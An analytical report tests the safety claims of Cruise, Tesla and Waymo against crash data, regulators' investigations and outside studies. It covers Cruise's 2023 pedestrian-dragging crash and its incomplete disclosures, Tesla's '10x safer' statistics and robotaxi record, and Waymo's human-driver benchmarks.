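In April 2023 Cruise published a safety record for its first million driverless miles, nearly all of them in San Francisco. It said its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a similar environment, 92% fewer collisions in which they were the primary contributor, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. That July it ran full-page newspaper advertisements with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". The headline gave no figure and did not mention Cruise's cars, so it cannot be tested on its own, though readers would have taken it as a comparison with them.

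In September the three figures rose to 65%, 94% and 74%. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, called the research behind them "the most precise study of human driving performance ever conducted", according to Hope (2023) in *Cruise Ride Hail Study Highlights Safety of Self-Driving Taxis*.

The reduction rose from 54% to 65% because Cruise changed the benchmark, not because its cars drove better. Both figures describe the same million miles. In April, Cruise put the human rate at a little more than one collision per 20,000 miles, or about 50 per million. The September study put it at one per 15,414 miles, or 65 per million. A 54% reduction from 50 and a 65% reduction from 65 both leave about 23 collisions.

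Yet the April post counted 36 collisions. Cruise explained that its sensors can detect "the lightest tap of a hand", so it compared only the collisions that the instruments in the human-driven cars would also have detected. Excluding the others is reasonable in principle, but it makes a large difference. With all 36 included, the September reduction would have been about 45%.

The human benchmark came from ride-hail drivers in leased cars in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018. A University of Michigan institute studied 1,149 cars over 5.4 million miles, and a Virginia Tech institute studied 89 cars over about 0.4 million. Some cars were in both groups, and the researchers used a statistical model to merge the two crash-rate estimates. The merged rate was higher than either estimate, which can be legitimate if each method misses crashes that the other catches. But Chen and Shladover (2024),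 in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, argue that the model may have counted some crashes twice because their two records did not quite match. They also object that the researchers had a "high confidence" rate for a small part of the city but used a higher rate for the whole city. Both would make Cruise look better compared with human drivers.

Chen and Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, made their own comparison, with funding from the California DMV. For human drivers, they used the mileage and crashes Uber reported to the CPUC for San Francisco in 2020. For Cruise, they combined CPUC mileage with state and federal crash reports from March 2022 to August 2023, and separated free rides from paid ones.

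| Driving in San Francisco | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Uber's human drivers, 2020 | 15.5 |
| Ride-hail drivers, Michigan data | 36.2 |
| Ride-hail drivers, Virginia Tech data | 50.5 |
| Ride-hail drivers, merged benchmark used by Cruise | 64.9 |
| Cruise, first million driverless miles, all collisions | 36 |
| Cruise, free driverless rides (Chen and Shladover) | 58.6 |
| Cruise, paid driverless rides (Chen and Shladover) | 63.9 |

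On these figures, Cruise crashed about four times as often as Uber's drivers. Most of the disagreement with Cruise comes from the human crash rate used for comparison, since the highest benchmark is more than four times the lowest. The Uber rate is probably too low, because its drivers may not report a scraped bumper, while federal rules required Cruise to report one. The Michigan and Virginia Tech rates are higher partly because instruments in the cars recorded bumps that drivers might never have reported.

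Different reporting rules are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Waymo reported under the same federal rules as Cruise and its rate was slightly below that of Uber's drivers. Cruise also did much of its driving at night, when the streets are emptier, which should have lowered its rate.

Chen and Shladover warn that the samples are too small to show whether the automated cars were more or less safe than human drivers. Cruise's figures are based on 44 crashes in about 727,000 miles. If its cars crashed as often as human drivers, chance alone would rarely produce a rate four times as high over that distance, so for crashes of all kinds the bigger problem is whether the counts are comparable. The mileage is also well short of Cruise's total, which had passed a million driverless miles by February 2023. If the federal crash reports covered driving that the CPUC mileage left out, the rate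 for free rides would be too high. The rate for paid rides is less vulnerable to this error because its crashes and miles both come from the CPUC's reports, but it is based on only 17 crashes.

The study's sample is too small to show whether Cruise's rate of injury crashes differed from that of Uber's drivers. Cruise had two injury crashes, and at the drivers' rate it would have had 2.7. Cruise's own claim also rests on few crashes. Its benchmark for "meaningful risk of injury" was one crash per 85,027 miles, counting any impact at 5 miles per hour or more. A 74% reduction from that leaves about three crashes in a million miles. Even if the benchmark is right, three crashes are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from 25% to 95%.

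The claim of fewer collisions overall is rated "mixed" because it held on the benchmark that Cruise commissioned but failed on the one drawn from state records. The other two claims, about injury risk and primary contribution, cannot be tested. According to Hope, the outside study covered only the overall crash rate, and Cruise worked out the other two comparisons itself. Cruise also decided which party had contributed more to each of its own collisions. In its April post, Cruise conceded that the record was "still in the early stages of gaining the statistical power" that many more miles would bring, but stated that its cars already drove more safely than the average human-operated vehicle.

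### The driving failure

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who had walked into a San Francisco crosswalk against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The fullest account is in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote it for the boards of Cruise and GM and attached a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

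Exponent found that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either. She landed in the lane less than a second before the car reached her. The car had only begun to brake when it hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, and it then stopped.

The car's serious failure was driving on after the collision. Just before impact, the sensors that the collision software relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but failed to recognize this because of an error in its map. So it set off again with the woman underneath and reached 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped after about 20 feet, when it detected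 that one wheel was not turning in step with the others. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise's percentages could not have captured this, because under its scheme the event would count as one collision with a risk of injury, with the Nissan's driver as the primary contributor. Cruise also said this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. But the April post had referred, without qualification, to "our safe driverless operations". Cruise contradicted that claim on 2 November, when it filed a recall of 950 cars to correct how they responded to a collision, acknowledging a safety defect across its driverless fleet.

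GM had also told investors early in 2023 that safety would remain "the gating metric" as Cruise expanded. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The cars kept running for another three weeks. GM had never said what level of risk would be too high, so the promise cannot be tested.

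### The disclosure failure

Cruise could have kept its regulators' trust despite the crash and the recall. By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 employees had learned that the car had dragged the woman. An engineer had posted the news on an internal channel at 3:45 a.m., and senior leaders discussed it before 7 a.m. Cruise then told some audiences more than others.

| Audience | What Cruise provided on 3 October | What came later |
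|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A 21-second video that stopped before the dragging, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately after impact | Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, and Cruise confirmed it publicly on 24 October |
| NHTSA | A video call in which the picture kept freezing and nobody mentioned the dragging, then the full video that afternoon | Two written reports omitted the dragging, and a third, on 3 November, included it |
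| California DMV | A video call without any mention of the dragging; the two sides dispute how much of the video played | Cruise uploaded the full video on 13 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, played several times, with answers to their questions | – |
| CPUC | A phone call without any mention of the dragging; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | Cruise sent the full video on 19 October |

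The statement to reporters is the clearest falsehood. Cruise's staff drafted it before they knew about the dragging, but kept giving it out into the afternoon, after senior communications staff had learned it was wrong. The head of communications argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

Cruise planned to play the video for regulators and wait for questions. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". But when the connection faltered and no questions came, nobody from Cruise raised it. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on the grounds that the car's behaviour posed a risk to the public and that Cruise had failed to disclose it.

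Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead them. Its best argument against intent is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to city officials the same day. But employees recalled colleagues saying after the DMV call that they had been lucky. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, did not interview the regulators, and described its conclusions as provisional.

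It is harder to blame a bad connection for the omissions in Cruise's written reports. NHTSA's order calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise left the first report largely to a paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging. He filed the second without review by a lawyer. In a September 2024 settlement, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete reports. NHTSA said Cruise had also amended four other crash reports to add detail, so the problem was not limited to this crash.

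That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise thereby admitted more than Quinn Emanuel had been willing to conclude ten months earlier. The admission also shows that Cruise did not keep another assurance in the April 2023 post, that it was "committed to continually monitor and report on our safety performance".

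Cruise accepted all of Quinn Emanuel's conclusions and said it was "profoundly remorseful" for the woman's injuries and for breaching the public's trust. Vogt and other senior executives left, and the company updated its software and created a chief safety officer role. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so Cruise never accumulated the driverless miles that might have settled the argument over its percentages.

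## How have Tesla's claims about self-driving safety held up?

Tesla's safety claims span a decade and several products, so they can be tracked for longer than Uber's or Cruise's. The company, led by Elon Musk, has sold two driver-assistance systems. Autopilot works mainly on motorways, while Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles city streets. Both are Level 2 systems, so a human must stay attentive. Since June 2025 Tesla has also run robotaxis on a modified version of FSD, at first with an employee in every car and later without one in some cars.

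### The hardware promise of 2016

In October 2016 Tesla announced that "all Tesla cars being produced now have full self-driving hardware", and that this hardware would allow a safety level "substantially greater than that of a human driver". Electrek (2026), a news site about electric cars, contrasts the first claim with Musk's later statements. *Tesla Probably Won’t Offer Autonomy Upgrades for Existing Vehicles* (Morris, 2016) reported that Tesla was billing the hardware as "Level 5", meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere. Tesla later sold Full Self-Driving (FSD) for as much as $15,000.

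Nobody could refute the promise for years because it depended on software that Tesla had not yet written. In October 2024, Musk conceded "some chance" that Hardware 3, the computer in cars built from 2019 to early 2023, "does not achieve the safety level that allows for unsupervised FSD", according to Xataka On. In April 2026, he told investors that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability", as Quartz (2026) reported. Cars built in 2016 had an even weaker computer, so his admission also covers them and shows that the 2016 assurance failed.

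Electrek reported that Tesla has offered affected owners discounted trade-ins or an upgrade that replaces the computer and every camera. In July Musk said he would rather install a newer computer, which won't enter production until about the middle of 2027.

### "10x safer"

Since 2018 Tesla has published quarterly figures on how far its cars travel between crashes. For the second quarter of 2025 it reported one crash per 6.69 million miles with its driver assistance on and one per 963,000 miles in Teslas without it, according to *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026).

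Executives used these figures to promote FSD. In July 2025 Vaibhav Taneja, the chief financial officer, told investors that "a car on FSD being 10x safer" would drive sales, and the chair of the board repeated the claim at the November shareholder meeting. There, Musk also showed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes" and said, "We almost feel comfortable allowing people to text and drive." These claims came after the first robotaxi rides but before Tesla took the employees out of the cars, so they count as assurances about that later launch.

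Reuters (2026) examined Tesla's method with 11 traffic-safety researchers, ten of whom called the result misleading marketing. The largest error was that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but compared them with federal data on all tow-away crashes, many of them too mild to trigger an airbag. The same federal data included a separate count of airbag crashes. When Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, used that count instead, the tenfold advantage shrank to about threefold.

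Road type accounts for more of the gap. Suppose that every driver, with or without Autopilot, has 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads. People who drive a third of their miles on motorways will average 1.5 crashes per million miles. If 95% of Autopilot miles are on motorways, the cars will average 0.58 while it is on. Tesla could then truthfully advertise 62% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot, even though the system had prevented none.

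In *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*, Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted Tesla's crash rates for motorway use and driver age. Tesla's earlier reports implied that its cars crashed 43% less often on Autopilot than when people drove them with only the basic safety features on. After Goodall adjusted for motorway use, the reduction was 10%. He calculated that adjusting for the age of Tesla's drivers would raise the reported crash rates by 11%. He could not compare Teslas directly with the general public because Tesla had not made clear how severe a crash had to be to be counted.

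Several other choices push in the same direction:

- The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of most makes have automatic emergency braking and similar features.
- Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30. A driver who grabs the wheel ten seconds before impact takes the crash out of FSD's total.
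- Drivers can switch the system off when the traffic looks difficult, which leaves the hardest miles to the humans.
- A crash that destroys the car's communications equipment may send Tesla no data at all, as a letter to NHTSA from two senators, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), points out.

Benedetti therefore warned against reading his threefold figure as the true benefit. It compares two groups of human drivers, one of which has FSD to help, so it gives little indication of how the software would do alone. Reuters also interviewed nine former "data labelers", who annotate video to train the software, and seven said they would not trust FSD to drive them. Their testimony shows that certain failures happen, such as not stopping for school buses, but not how often, because they reviewed clips that Tesla had picked out.

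In November 2025 Tesla dropped Autopilot miles from the calculation, which removed some of the motorway bias, but it kept the mismatched crash definitions. It then claimed a sevenfold advantage, which Musk's chart showed as "85%". Tesla has also presented its statistics to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands to win approval for FSD, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026).

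Tesla's "10x safer" claim did not hold up, since a like-for-like count of the same crashes gives about 3x. The 85% claim is almost certainly too high, but outsiders can't work out the right number or rule out a real benefit because Tesla keeps the underlying crash data secret. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, and it still warns on its website that FSD requires "active driver supervision".

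### What regulators found

A system can have a low average crash rate and still contain a serious defect. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after Teslas using it repeatedly hit emergency vehicles. By the time the agency closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes and identified at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. It concluded that Autopilot did too little to check that drivers were paying attention, given how freely they could use the system. Tesla disagreed with the analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, and sent them a software update with more warnings.

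Crashes continued after the update, and drivers could easily reverse part of it, so NHTSA soon opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The inquiry was still active in May 2026. Earlier in 2023, after a recall over FSD's behaviour at junctions, Musk had called the word "recall" "anachronistic and just flat wrong!" for a software update. He has a point that the word brings to mind a misleading image, but a recall by download still acknowledges a safety defect.

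The most advanced inquiry into FSD concerns poor visibility. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and relied on cameras, with software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust obscured their view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect that the cameras' view was impaired, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla calculated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. It began work on that update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Limits in Tesla's data may also have led it to underreport such crashes.

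Tesla told investors in April 2025, two months before the Austin launch, that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminated glare. Almost a year later, NHTSA still had no information on when the company had deployed it or in which cars, so that assurance cannot be tested. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. The inquiry now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA has since asked Tesla whether each of 15 marketing statements by the company and Musk implied more automation than the cars had, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting.

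A separate inquiry covers 58 incidents in which cars on FSD ran red lights, crossed into oncoming lanes or broke other traffic laws, Electrek reported, and another concerns how Tesla reports crashes. None of these inquiries has produced a finding that FSD is defective. A system reported as "engaged" is also not always to blame for a crash. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. But in a Florida case, a jury held Tesla partly responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, a verdict Tesla has appealed.

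In 2022, California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) and with a statement that the system could make trips with no action from the person in the driver's seat. An administrative law judge agreed in December 2025 that the marketing was deceptive and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. Instead of suspending them immediately, the DMV gave Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla replied that "not one single customer" had reported a problem. It had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of FSD, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. The regulator thus rejected the claim that the driver need do nothing, but the case did not measure how safe the cars were.

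### The robotaxis in Austin

In January 2025, Musk told investors that Teslas with nobody at the wheel would carry paying passengers in Austin, Texas, that June. He described the software as a "generalized AI solution" that needed no "high-precision maps of a locality". Shortly before the launch, he wrote that Tesla was being "super paranoid about safety".

The service opened on 22 June with about a dozen cars in a small area, each with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat and more staff watching remotely. That was more cautious than Musk's January forecast had suggested, and it fits his later "super paranoid" assurance, but that assurance cannot be tested because it specifies no outcome. The claim about maps cannot be tested either. Former employees told Reuters that Tesla spent months filming and annotating the streets of the service area, which would undercut the claim, but they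 are unnamed and Tesla has not given its side.

By mid-January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes to NHTSA. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) cites Electrek's estimate that the fleet had driven about 800,000 paid miles, which works out to one crash per 57,000 miles. Tesla says average drivers have one minor collision per 229,000 miles, so several outlets concluded that the robotaxis crashed four times as often as human drivers.

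Chance alone can't explain a gap of that size. For a fleet with 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, the 95% Poisson range for the long-run average over that distance is 7.7 to 23.5 crashes, or between one per 105,000 miles and one per 34,000. A fleet that matched Tesla's figure for human drivers would average 3.5 crashes over the same distance, and its chance of having 14 or more would be less than 1 in 50,000.

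As with Cruise, though, the two numbers measure different things, and the robotaxi total includes bumps that few human drivers would report. Of the five crashes in December and January, one involved a car backing into a pole or tree at 1 mile per hour, another a car backing into an object at 2 mph, and a third a stationary car and a bus. In the most worrying crash, a car drove straight into a fixed object at 17 mph. Tesla's figure for human drivers draws on federal data based largely on police reports. Jang estimates that about a quarter of automated-car crashes merit a police report. If that held for Tesla's 14 crashes, three or four would count, or about one per 229,000 miles, the same as the human rate.

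That calculation uses an industry average, and three or four crashes are too few to support any conclusion. The mileage is also uncertain. It covers paid trips, while some of the crashes may have happened when the cars were driving between passengers, which would make the robotaxis look worse than they are. But every car had a monitor who could stop it, so the record overstates what the software could do by itself.

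Sorting the 14 crashes by severity could have settled much of this, but Tesla redacted the crash narratives needed to do so as confidential business information. Gioino found that no other company hid the details of all its crashes. Tesla also got at least one severity rating wrong at first. It listed a July 2025 collision as "property damage only" and later amended the report to record that someone had gone to hospital.

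### After the monitors left

Musk said in December 2025 that driving without supervision was "pretty much solved", and on 22 January 2026 Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, gives the latest count, 43 crashes since July 2025, including 19 with a monitor on board and 24 without. The cars without monitors had driven nearly 2 million miles through September.

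| Record | Crashes | Approximate miles | Miles per crash | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis with monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| Robotaxis without monitors, to September 2026 | 24 | 2 million | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |
| Average drivers, minor collisions (Tesla's figure) | – | – | 229,000 | – |

The two robotaxi ranges overlap, so these figures do not show whether removing the monitors changed the crash rate. Motorhead stresses that driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but crashes per mile may well have fallen. Tesla had reported only a little over 380,000 driverless miles by late July, so most of the 2 million came afterwards.

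Tesla said on an earnings call that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. By then the driverless cars had had at least six reportable crashes, and Tesla did not define "notable", so the claim cannot be tested. Even on a generous reading it would prove little, because a system no safer than the human drivers in Waymo's benchmark would have a 24% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash.

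The injury record since then is more encouraging for Tesla than the crash count. Motorhead lists one driverless crash with an injury through September. Human drivers in Phoenix, the safer of the two cities whose Waymo benchmarks appear above, would have had about four over 2 million miles. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have one or none by chance about one time in ten. The reported injuries can also be slight. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a September report from Dallas, filed as a minor injury with hospitalisation. The robotaxi had driven over a pothole at 29 miles per hour, and a passenger said they had sought medical care.

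As that example shows, some robotaxi narratives have become readable. They describe five crashes in which a remote employee was driving the car, a detail missing from the crash counts. In four of the five, the car had first stopped or been unable to go on. Tesla still reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five. The more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, have filed since 2021 describe no crash of this kind. Remote driving can be a sensible way to free a stuck car, but it fits poorly with the claim that unsupervised driving was "pretty much solved". That claim did not specify a level of safety, so it cannot be tested against crash data.

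Tesla has continued to redact information about crashes involving customers' own cars. In September 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deaths in crashes with Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla had redacted the reasons. Two months later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in the federal files, but Tesla had redacted the reasons there too.

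### The Cybercab and its certificate

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that the car complied with all applicable federal safety standards. US carmakers normally certify their own vehicles in this way. The dispute is over which standards apply, since several assume that a car has the controls the Cybercab lacks. *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026) reports that Tesla says those standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

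NHTSA announced an inquiry the next day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and will examine the data behind the certificate and how much Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards did not apply.

Zoox, whose robotaxi also has no steering wheel, asked for an exemption and in July 2026 received approval for a limited commercial service, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. Like Tesla, Zoox had at first certified its own vehicle, in 2022, and NHTSA investigated that decision for more than two years. In 2025 the agency granted a first exemption, for demonstrations, and Zoox agreed to withdraw its statements that the vehicle met the standards. To get an exemption, a company must show the regulator why its design is safe enough without the missing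 parts, whereas under self-certification the regulator sees that argument only if it asks for it.

The standards may soon change. NHTSA has begun eight rulemakings, covering brake pedals and mirrors among other things, but its existing rules stay in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). Tesla's assurance that the Cybercab complies cannot be tested yet. If the agency decides that Tesla needed an exemption, that assurance will have failed, even if the Cybercab never hurts anyone.

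The Cybercab's crash record is too short to show whether Tesla's safety claims have held up. Tesla had reported eight crashes by mid-November, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and four involved versions with a steering wheel and a human supervisor. Several were trivial, such as being rear-ended in traffic. A crash in Austin at 5 miles per hour sent someone to hospital with a minor injury, and Tesla listed the injuries from a collision at 53 miles per hour as "unknown". NHTSA is also weighing a petition, supported by three videos, that alleges Tesla's robotaxis speed through active school zones. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) records no resulting crashes or injuries, and the agency has yet to decide whether to investigate.

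## How have the claims of Waymo and other driverless operators held up?

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has driven more miles with nobody at the wheel than any other US operator. It also publishes its mileage, so outsiders can test its claims more thoroughly than Tesla's or Cruise's. Its broad claim that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers has held up so far, but its narrower claim that a software update had fixed its cars' behavior around school buses has not held up.

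### What Waymo said before its launches

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began a limited service in Austin in 2024. Its formal assurance before each release is about the process it follows. Waymo says that it tests every candidate version against set criteria and assembles a safety case to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". It keeps this assurance separate from its crash comparisons, which it says do not establish how safe is safe enough. Outsiders cannot test the assurance because they cannot inspect all the evidence behind the safety case.

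The driverless record at the first of these launches was short. In October 2020 Waymo published its crash history for 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, but a trained person was behind the wheel for all except 65,000 of them. Human drivers in Phoenix average about 0.13 injury crashes per 65,000 miles, so the driverless miles could show almost nothing about safety.

Waymo also says experience builds confidence that its process will "yield similar safety impact results" in new areas. This claim can be tested because Waymo publishes results by city.

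Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, has avoided promising that nobody will die. In October 2025, an interviewer asked her whether society would accept a death potentially caused by a robotaxi, and she said it would. When Waymo's staff discuss fatal crashes, she added, "we don't say 'whether.' We say 'when.' And we plan for them", according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. A fatal crash would therefore not contradict her. But she did not say how often such crashes would happen, so checking how safe the cars are requires the published comparisons.

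### How the evidence grew

| Driverless miles | Who made the comparison | Result against human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million | Swiss Re with Waymo | 76% fewer property-damage claims, no bodily-injury claims |
| 7.1 million | Waymo | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer injury crashes |
| 25.3 million | Swiss Re with Waymo | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer bodily-injury claims |
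| About 50 million | IIHS | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| 71.1 million | Waymo | 71% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment |
| 271.3 million | Waymo | 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment, 95% fewer with a serious injury or death |

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 80% after 7.1 million miles and 82% after 271.3 million. Waymo refined its benchmark in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but if the early result had been luck, it should have shrunk as the mileage grew 38-fold.

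The latest percentages and differences that Waymo publishes, which run through June 2026, imply that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, while Waymo had three. For crashes with any injury, the numbers are about 1,024 and 183. Three is a small count, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance alone. If the benchmark is right, the 95% range for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85% to 99%.

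The expectation about new cities has also held up where Waymo reports results. Its injury-crash rate is 71% below the benchmark in Phoenix, 90% below in San Francisco, 65% below in Los Angeles, 84% below in Austin and 87% below in Atlanta. Atlanta has the shortest record, at 8.6 million miles. Waymo had about seven injury crashes there, and human drivers would have had 56 over the same distance. Waymo has since started in other cities, including Dallas, but has driven too few miles there to include them in these comparisons.

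### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of how far people drive in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense parts of a city. Without that weighting, a fleet that drove mainly downtown would be compared partly with drivers in quiet suburbs.

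A fair comparison between robotaxis and human drivers counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. The second rate is the comparable one, because a fleet operator records a crash whenever one of its cars is involved. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower number would make the fleet look about 1.8 times as bad as it was.

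The allowance for unreported injury crashes is the step most open to dispute, because the 32% figure is a national estimate. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from about 1,024 to 696, and Waymo's estimated reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Some crashes involving airbag deployments or serious injuries probably go unreported too, but Waymo makes no adjustment for them, so those two comparisons are less favourable to Waymo than they might be.

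### Objections to the comparison

The human benchmark is an average that includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. A robotaxi that beats this average might still be worse than a sober person in a new car. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows the effect of adding them to today's traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are fair, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a ride with a careful friend would want a comparison with careful drivers.

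Robotaxis also travel empty between rides, with no driver to get hurt, which could lower the injury count even if the driving is no better. But Waymo counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, and an airbag can deploy whether or not anyone is in the seat, so empty seats probably explain little of the reduction in injuries.

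Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if something touched its car, because police data on human drivers work the same way. That makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out harm that a badly placed robotaxi causes to others without being touched. The October 2025 pickup crash on US 101 would not count, because nothing touched the Waymo and because it happened on a freeway. The benchmark also does not adjust for time of day.

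The count of serious injuries may be slightly low because Waymo relies on police reports to confirm them and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Even if ten such cases had been serious, the reduction would still be about 78%.

Quartz reported that critics have asked for more independent evaluation because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo has partly met this request. Its methods have passed peer review, and it publishes its mileage and the federal report number of each crash. Other researchers can therefore repeat the calculation, but they have to trust Waymo's mileage figures.

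### What outsiders found

Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. Claims are a useful check because they do not depend on a police officer attending or on how Waymo describes a crash, and an injured person has a financial reason to file one. Claims against Waymo also tend to involve crashes that its car caused, because if another driver runs into the back of a Waymo, the claim normally goes to that driver's insurer.

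The larger study, of 25.3 million miles, also compared Waymo with recent human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that the reductions barely changed, at 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury. So having newer cars explains little of Waymo's advantage, though the comparison does not separate out drunk or distracted drivers. Swiss Re carried out both studies with Waymo, which limits their independence.

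The July 2026 study by IIHS is more independent. IIHS took the federal crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others filed from 2021 to 2024, and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads. It then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. A deployed airbag counted as a reason to report, but a complaint of pain from someone who left the scene did not. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met this standard.

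Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. IIHS could not calculate a rate for the other companies because none of them had published its mileage. The researchers had to make many judgements about severity, and they too relied on Waymo's mileage. But IIHS did not build the cars, and it reached the same broad conclusion as Waymo using a different method.

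### Why 68%, 82% and 95% can all be right

The three percentages are reductions in crashes of different severity. IIHS's 68% covers all crashes serious enough to report to the police, including many that only damage property. Waymo's 82% covers crashes that injure someone, and its 95% covers crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, nearly the same as Waymo's 82%.

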